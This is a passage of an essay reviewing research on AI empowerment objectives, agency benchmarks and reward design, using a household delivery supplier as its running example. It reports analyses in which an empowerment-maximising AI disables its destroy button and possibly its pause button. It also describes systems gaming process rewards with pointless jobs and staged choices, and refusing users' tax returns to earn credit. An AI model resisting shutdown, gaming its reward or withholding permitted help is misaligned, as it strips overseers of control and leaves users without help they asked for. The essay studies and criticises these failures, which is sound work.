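| Guesses between two goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
| Guesses among every square | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |

The assistants that guessed the person's goal sometimes put a block on the square the person was trying to reach. The empowering assistant avoided this but took longer. So if an AI system can predict what a household wants, empowering the household makes the system's help slower. The main practical advantage of empowerment appears when predictions fail. Someone who agrees with Sen about the perfect planner would accept the extra steps anyway.

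### A measure of human power

Empowerment ignores people's mistakes and has no rule for sharing power among several people. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, designed a measure that deals with both. The calculation has several steps:

1. List events that a person might want to bring about, such as living by the sea. The AI system doesn't try to guess which of them the person actually wants.
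2. For each goal, estimate the probability V that the person would achieve it if they tried, allowing for habits, errors and other people's behaviour.
3. Combine the goals into that person's power, W = log₂ X, where X is the sum of V² over all the goals.
4. Combine everyone's power in a way that gives priority to people who have little.
5. Add up the results over time, giving later years less weight.

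Squaring V rewards reliability. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has X = 2 and 1 bit of power, while someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has X = 4 × (½)² = 1 and 0 bits.

In the simplest version of step 4, the system tries to reduce the sum of 1/X. If one person has an X of 16 and another has an X of 2, the sum is 0.56. Doubling the first person's X only lowers it to 0.53, but doubling the second person's lowers it to 0.31, so the system helps the person with fewer options. The system also favours actions that score well on this measure without always taking the best one. Heitzig and Potham want this because the measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and maximising it fully could damage them.

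They tested the idea in another small grid, where a locked door stood between a simulated person and the goal. A robot had to learn what to do without knowing the goal. In all five training runs it collected the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This is a proof of concept with one simulated person, so it is weak evidence of how a system that feeds a city would behave.

Such a system might limit how many options it offers a person. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, show that the best number is about e^β − 1, where β measures how reliably the person picks the option they want. This gives about 6 options when β is 2 and 19 when β is 3. A system that maximised empowerment in Klyubin's sense would offer as many as possible.

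The system would also check its instructions. Suppose someone gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of getting what they want by 1%. In the paper's model, acting on the first order scores 0.89 out of 1. Asking for one confirmation raises the score to 0.96, but asking for a second lowers it slightly. The system would also make binding promises, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. For example, a supplier trained this way might promise in advance to honour cancellations.

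But the system might not let people get rid of it. According to the same analysis, it would usually leave a pause button working but disable a button that destroyed it, because destroying it would permanently deprive people of its help. If it were helpful enough, it might disable the pause button as well. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether this is undesirable, since the system would do it only when that increased human power overall. It seems clearly undesirable for the delivery household, which would be unable to dismiss its supplier. The right to dismiss an AI system should therefore be a fixed rule rather than a quantity the system can trade off.

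### Assistants that stop at the decision

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, later applied empowerment to language models by training coding assistants to finish the predictable part of a program and then stop. Their method doesn't require anyone to rate the suggestions. It takes existing programs and uses a language model to estimate how likely each continuation is. If the next four words have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3, the probability of the whole continuation falls from 0.81 after three words to 0.24 after four. With a threshold of 0.7, the assistant learns to write three words and leave the fourth to the programmer.

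In tests with a simulated programmer, the empowering assistant more than doubled the success rate compared with the strongest alternative. Ellis and colleagues also asked 18 people to try it and an untrained assistant limited to short suggestions. Of these participants, 78% said they would rather use the empowering assistant. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the untrained one, and people accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2%. The tasks were competitive programming problems, and the study didn't measure whether participants learned more or felt more in control.

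A shopping assistant could work in a similar way, reordering washing-up liquid and leaving the choice of a flat to the household. But this method finds the decisions that are hard to predict, which may not be the ones people want to make themselves. A husband may write much the same message in every anniversary card. An assistant could save him time by filling it in, but the message matters because he writes it himself.

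Empowering one person can also take power from someone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) give the example of an assistant that keeps booking the best meeting rooms for a manager, leaving colleagues with fewer times to meet. They trained assistants to empower one user in randomly generated grids that also contained a bystander, and measured the bystander's empowerment by how much the bystander's actions affected what happened. Compared with a reference assistant, the trained one reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of the grids, depending on conditions.

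A more capable assistant didn't always do more harm. With the layouts held fixed, the results varied greatly with what the assistant was trained to maximise, so developers may be able to reduce the harm by counting bystanders in the objective. For household deliveries, these would include neighbours who still rely on the local shops.

### Beyond preferences

Most assistants learn partly from people's ratings of their answers, which treats preferences as the standard of good help. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and co-authors argue this is a mistake. Preferences record which option someone ranks higher, but not the values behind the ranking or which preferences deserve to be satisfied. Zhi-Xuan and co-authors would instead hold AI systems to standards suited to their social role, which the people affected would negotiate. For example, a good tutor should do less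 of the work for someone than a good caterer should for the same person.

Alex John London and Hoda Heidari use the capability approach for a similar purpose in *Beneficent Intelligence*, also from 2024. On their account, an AI system benefits people if it makes them better able to pursue their own life plans while respecting their basic rights. They count deception, exploitation, domination and unjustified paternalism as ways a system can fail people. Paying the neighbours to help and hiding it from the household would fail this standard even if the household were delighted. Heitzig and Potham object that the approach requires an AI system to understand a great deal about what things mean to people, and requires someone to list the fundamental capabilities. Their own measure avoids both requirements but treats all goals as equally worth having.

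In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue that AI systems should actively support human flourishing as well as prevent harm. They want users to choose what the system helps them pursue, with the option of a system that simply follows instructions. They contrast "consented guidance", which a person has authorised, with "technocratic imposition". The paper sets out a research agenda, so there are no results yet to show whether a system can offer consented guidance without also imposing goals on users.

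### Testing assistants

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested 25 language models on six behaviours that they think support people's agency. For each behaviour, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model wrote 3,000 candidate messages from imaginary users, and the researchers kept a varied set of 500. Another OpenAI model, o3, marked the replies, starting from 10 points and deducting some for each fault. The average scores were low:

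| Behaviour | What a high-scoring assistant does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid Value Manipulation | Accepts a user's odd but harmless values | 42.1% |
| Correct Misinformation | Points out a false claim in the user's message | 39.6% |
| Defer Important Decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage Learning | Helps the user work out an answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain Social Boundaries | Declines to become a partner or personal adviser | 33.0% |
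| Ask Clarifying Questions | Asks for missing information before answering | 24.2% |

No company's models did well on every measure. Anthropic's scored highest on deferring important decisions, at 59.5%, compared with 17.8% for xAI's. But Anthropic's scored lowest on avoiding value manipulation, because they tended to talk users out of unusual priorities. Scores also changed sharply between versions. On maintaining social boundaries, Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% and Claude 4 models between 12% and 24%. The models in the study have since been replaced, so the figures are a poor guide to today's assistants.

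The researchers also asked 468 people to assess 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, agreement between o3's marks and the average human mark was 0.58, while agreement between each person's marks and the average of the others was only 0.32. This supports using a model as the marker, but also suggests that people disagree a lot about what supports agency.

Some of the disagreement is probably about values. In the tests of important decisions, users ask the assistant to decide for them, giving reasons such as stress, and an assistant that recommends an option loses marks. Yet about half of the patients in Levinson's survey wanted their doctor to make the final decision. An assistant that lays out the options and then answers the question may be giving people what they want from a good doctor. Sturgeon and colleagues themselves say developers shouldn't treat the scores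 as a target to maximise.

One reason to study real users is that imaginary ones can't regret anything. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. A language model rated each conversation for the risk of three harms: false beliefs about reality, value judgements that aren't really the user's own, and actions that don't fit the user's values. On a set of conversations that people had also rated, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of theirs on a four-level scale.

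Severe risks were rare. The most common, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would still be 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. Some users repeatedly asked Claude what to say to a romantic partner and sent its text word for word, and some of them later wrote things like "it wasn't me".

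Users' immediate ratings were a poor warning sign of harm. Users gave more thumbs-up ratings than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms. Ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values. But users who had come to believe something false gave higher ratings than average, presumably because they hadn't noticed. Asking people again later would catch actions that went against their values, but not false beliefs they still hadn't noticed.

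Training on ratings might therefore encourage these patterns. Sharma and colleagues checked this with 360 artificial conversations designed to prompt a model to take over. They generated 32 replies to each and used a preference model, which predicts which replies people would prefer, to pick the best. The replies it picked took over about as often as replies chosen at random. Training an AI system to score well with this preference model might not make the problem much worse, but it wouldn't fix it.

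The study didn't follow these people outside the chat, so it can't show how many of their lives went worse. It also counts lost skills as harm only if people need them to understand their situation or act on their values. Someone who can't navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less empowered on this definition. Forgetting how to plan a week's meals would likewise count only if the household needed that skill to live as it wanted, for instance when it tried to leave its supplier.

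Companies also write documents describing how their models should behave and use them to generate training data. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want a programming lesson, but someone who has said they want to improve probably does. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while caring that they have other people to turn to. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section to its equivalent document, the Model Spec, that discourages behaviour likely to isolate users or make them emotionally reliant. These aims are sensible, but they require a model to judge from a conversation what someone would think of their own habits a year later.

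None of these tests covers a system that supplies people's goods. To test the delivery household's system, testers would need to do more than compare baskets. They could change an order and see whether the delivery changes, try to cancel and count the days until the cash arrives, and ask household members six months later whether they still want the arrangement. A system that fills perfect baskets but keeps sending the old order after a change would rightly fail.

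### How rewards for process go wrong

Once a reward includes process, training will lead the system to exploit any gap between what the reward measures and what people care about. The most obvious example is pointless jobs. If a system gets credit for every household that earns its bundle, the easiest approach may be to create work that nobody needs, as in the pretend office. An auditor could detect this by setting the workers' output aside for a month and seeing whether anyone outside the scheme complains. The auditor could also tell the workers the truth about their jobs, offer them the same income without the work, and count how many stay.

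A sensible safeguard is to give a system credit only for work that someone other than the system has asked for. That wouldn't rule out publicly created jobs, such as the carpentry and gardening in the Marienthal programme, which produced things people could use. Some workers might knowingly choose the pretend office for the companionship, and a system could help them keep it as a club, but it shouldn't get credit for making them useful.

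Staged choices are harder to detect. Suppose a supplier wants a household to take its standard box, so it offers that box alongside two dreadful ones. The supplier would deliver any of the three, so the household's empowerment is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, the same as if all three boxes were good. Some researchers, including Ellis and Yang, use a version called effective empowerment, which is based on how people actually behave. If the household picks the standard box 99% of the time and each of the others 0.5%, its effective empowerment is only 0.09 bits.

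Effective empowerment detects the trick, but it gives the same low score to a household that loves the standard box and has two excellent alternatives. Training might then push the assistant to make contented people vary their dinners. A real right to decline all the boxes and take the cash is a better safeguard because it makes it much harder for the supplier to profit from bad alternatives. Auditors could also let a rival supplier write some of the menus and see whether households choose differently.

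A system could also withhold help to make people try. Suppose a completed tax return is worth 1 point, and the developers have added 0.4 points for attempting the task alone. The system can always complete the return correctly, while its user would succeed 70% of the time. Refusing to help scores 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, compared with 1 for helping, so the system refuses, and three users in ten don't get their return done. Complaints and long waits among people who had asked for a direct answer would be signs of this.

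The first guard against withheld help is to require a minimum level of provision before giving any credit for process, so that nobody goes without food or misses a deadline for the sake of their development. The second is to give that credit only when people have asked to do the task themselves. In HumanAgencyBench's learning tests, users explicitly ask for guidance without the answer, so an assistant that withholds the answer is doing what they want. The same reply would be unhelpful to someone who asked for the answer.

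Finally, a system may supply options nobody wants. A choice of 32 brands of washing-up liquid is worth 5 bits if each brand counts as a separate goal, while a choice between two towns to live in is worth 1. A system could therefore raise its score by offering all 32 brands while closing off one of the towns. To find out which options matter, researchers could ask how much people would have to be paid to give them up. If a household would give up 31 of the brands for nothing, the system shouldn't get 5 bits of credit for supplying them.

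Heitzig and Potham suggest that a system could weight goals by how likely people are to have them, and update the weights as it learns. This would favour the towns over the detergent. But the system would then need to know what people want, which their measure was designed to avoid, and the weights could shift towards wants that the system had created. Developers would have to choose between counting trivial options and relying on the system's estimates of what its users want.

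### The charge of paternalism

Someone who comes home tired and wants dinner may find all this insulting. If they are happy with deliveries, why should developers build a system that keeps inviting them to choose?

The charge of paternalism is fair against some of these designs, such as those that make an assistant refuse to do a tax return when asked, or that mark it down for answering a question because the user ought to decide alone. The charge is weaker against a reward for keeping options open. A system can deliver dinner every night without ever asking about it and still make sure the household could switch to cash tomorrow. Like the bookkeeper who lives on the fund, the household loses nothing by leaving the other option unused.

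Leaving process out of the objective doesn't make a system neutral either. In the first example, nobody had asked the household whether it wanted the system to take over. Developers have to choose some objective, and one that takes decisions away from people by default seems at least as presumptuous as one that lets them keep deciding.

Crediting only what people endorse on reflection is meant to keep the developers' own ideals out of the reward, but what people endorse on reflection can conflict with what they ask for. Suppose someone tells an assistant never to send angry messages before morning, and the next month, at midnight, asks it to write and send one to their sister. Laukkonen and colleagues would call following the earlier rule consented guidance, because the user set the rule. If there were no rule, the assistant could ask once whether to wait until morning and then do what the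 user says. Refusing would put its own view of the family above the user's.

This deference has limits. Sharma and colleagues think immediate safety should come before empowerment when someone is in acute crisis. Endorsement is also weak evidence if the system has spent years shaping what people endorse. Developers could reduce this problem a little by having someone other than the supplier ask people about the arrangement.

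The hardest case is a household that understands all this and would happily give up its right to leave. Suppose keeping the cash option open costs each household 200 a year, and 49 out of 50 never use it and would rather have the money. Charging those 49 can be justified as protecting the fiftieth household, much as people pay for a fire service they hope never to call, even though it looks paternalistic. The option depends on shops and payment systems that all the households share, so if those close, the fiftieth household loses it too.
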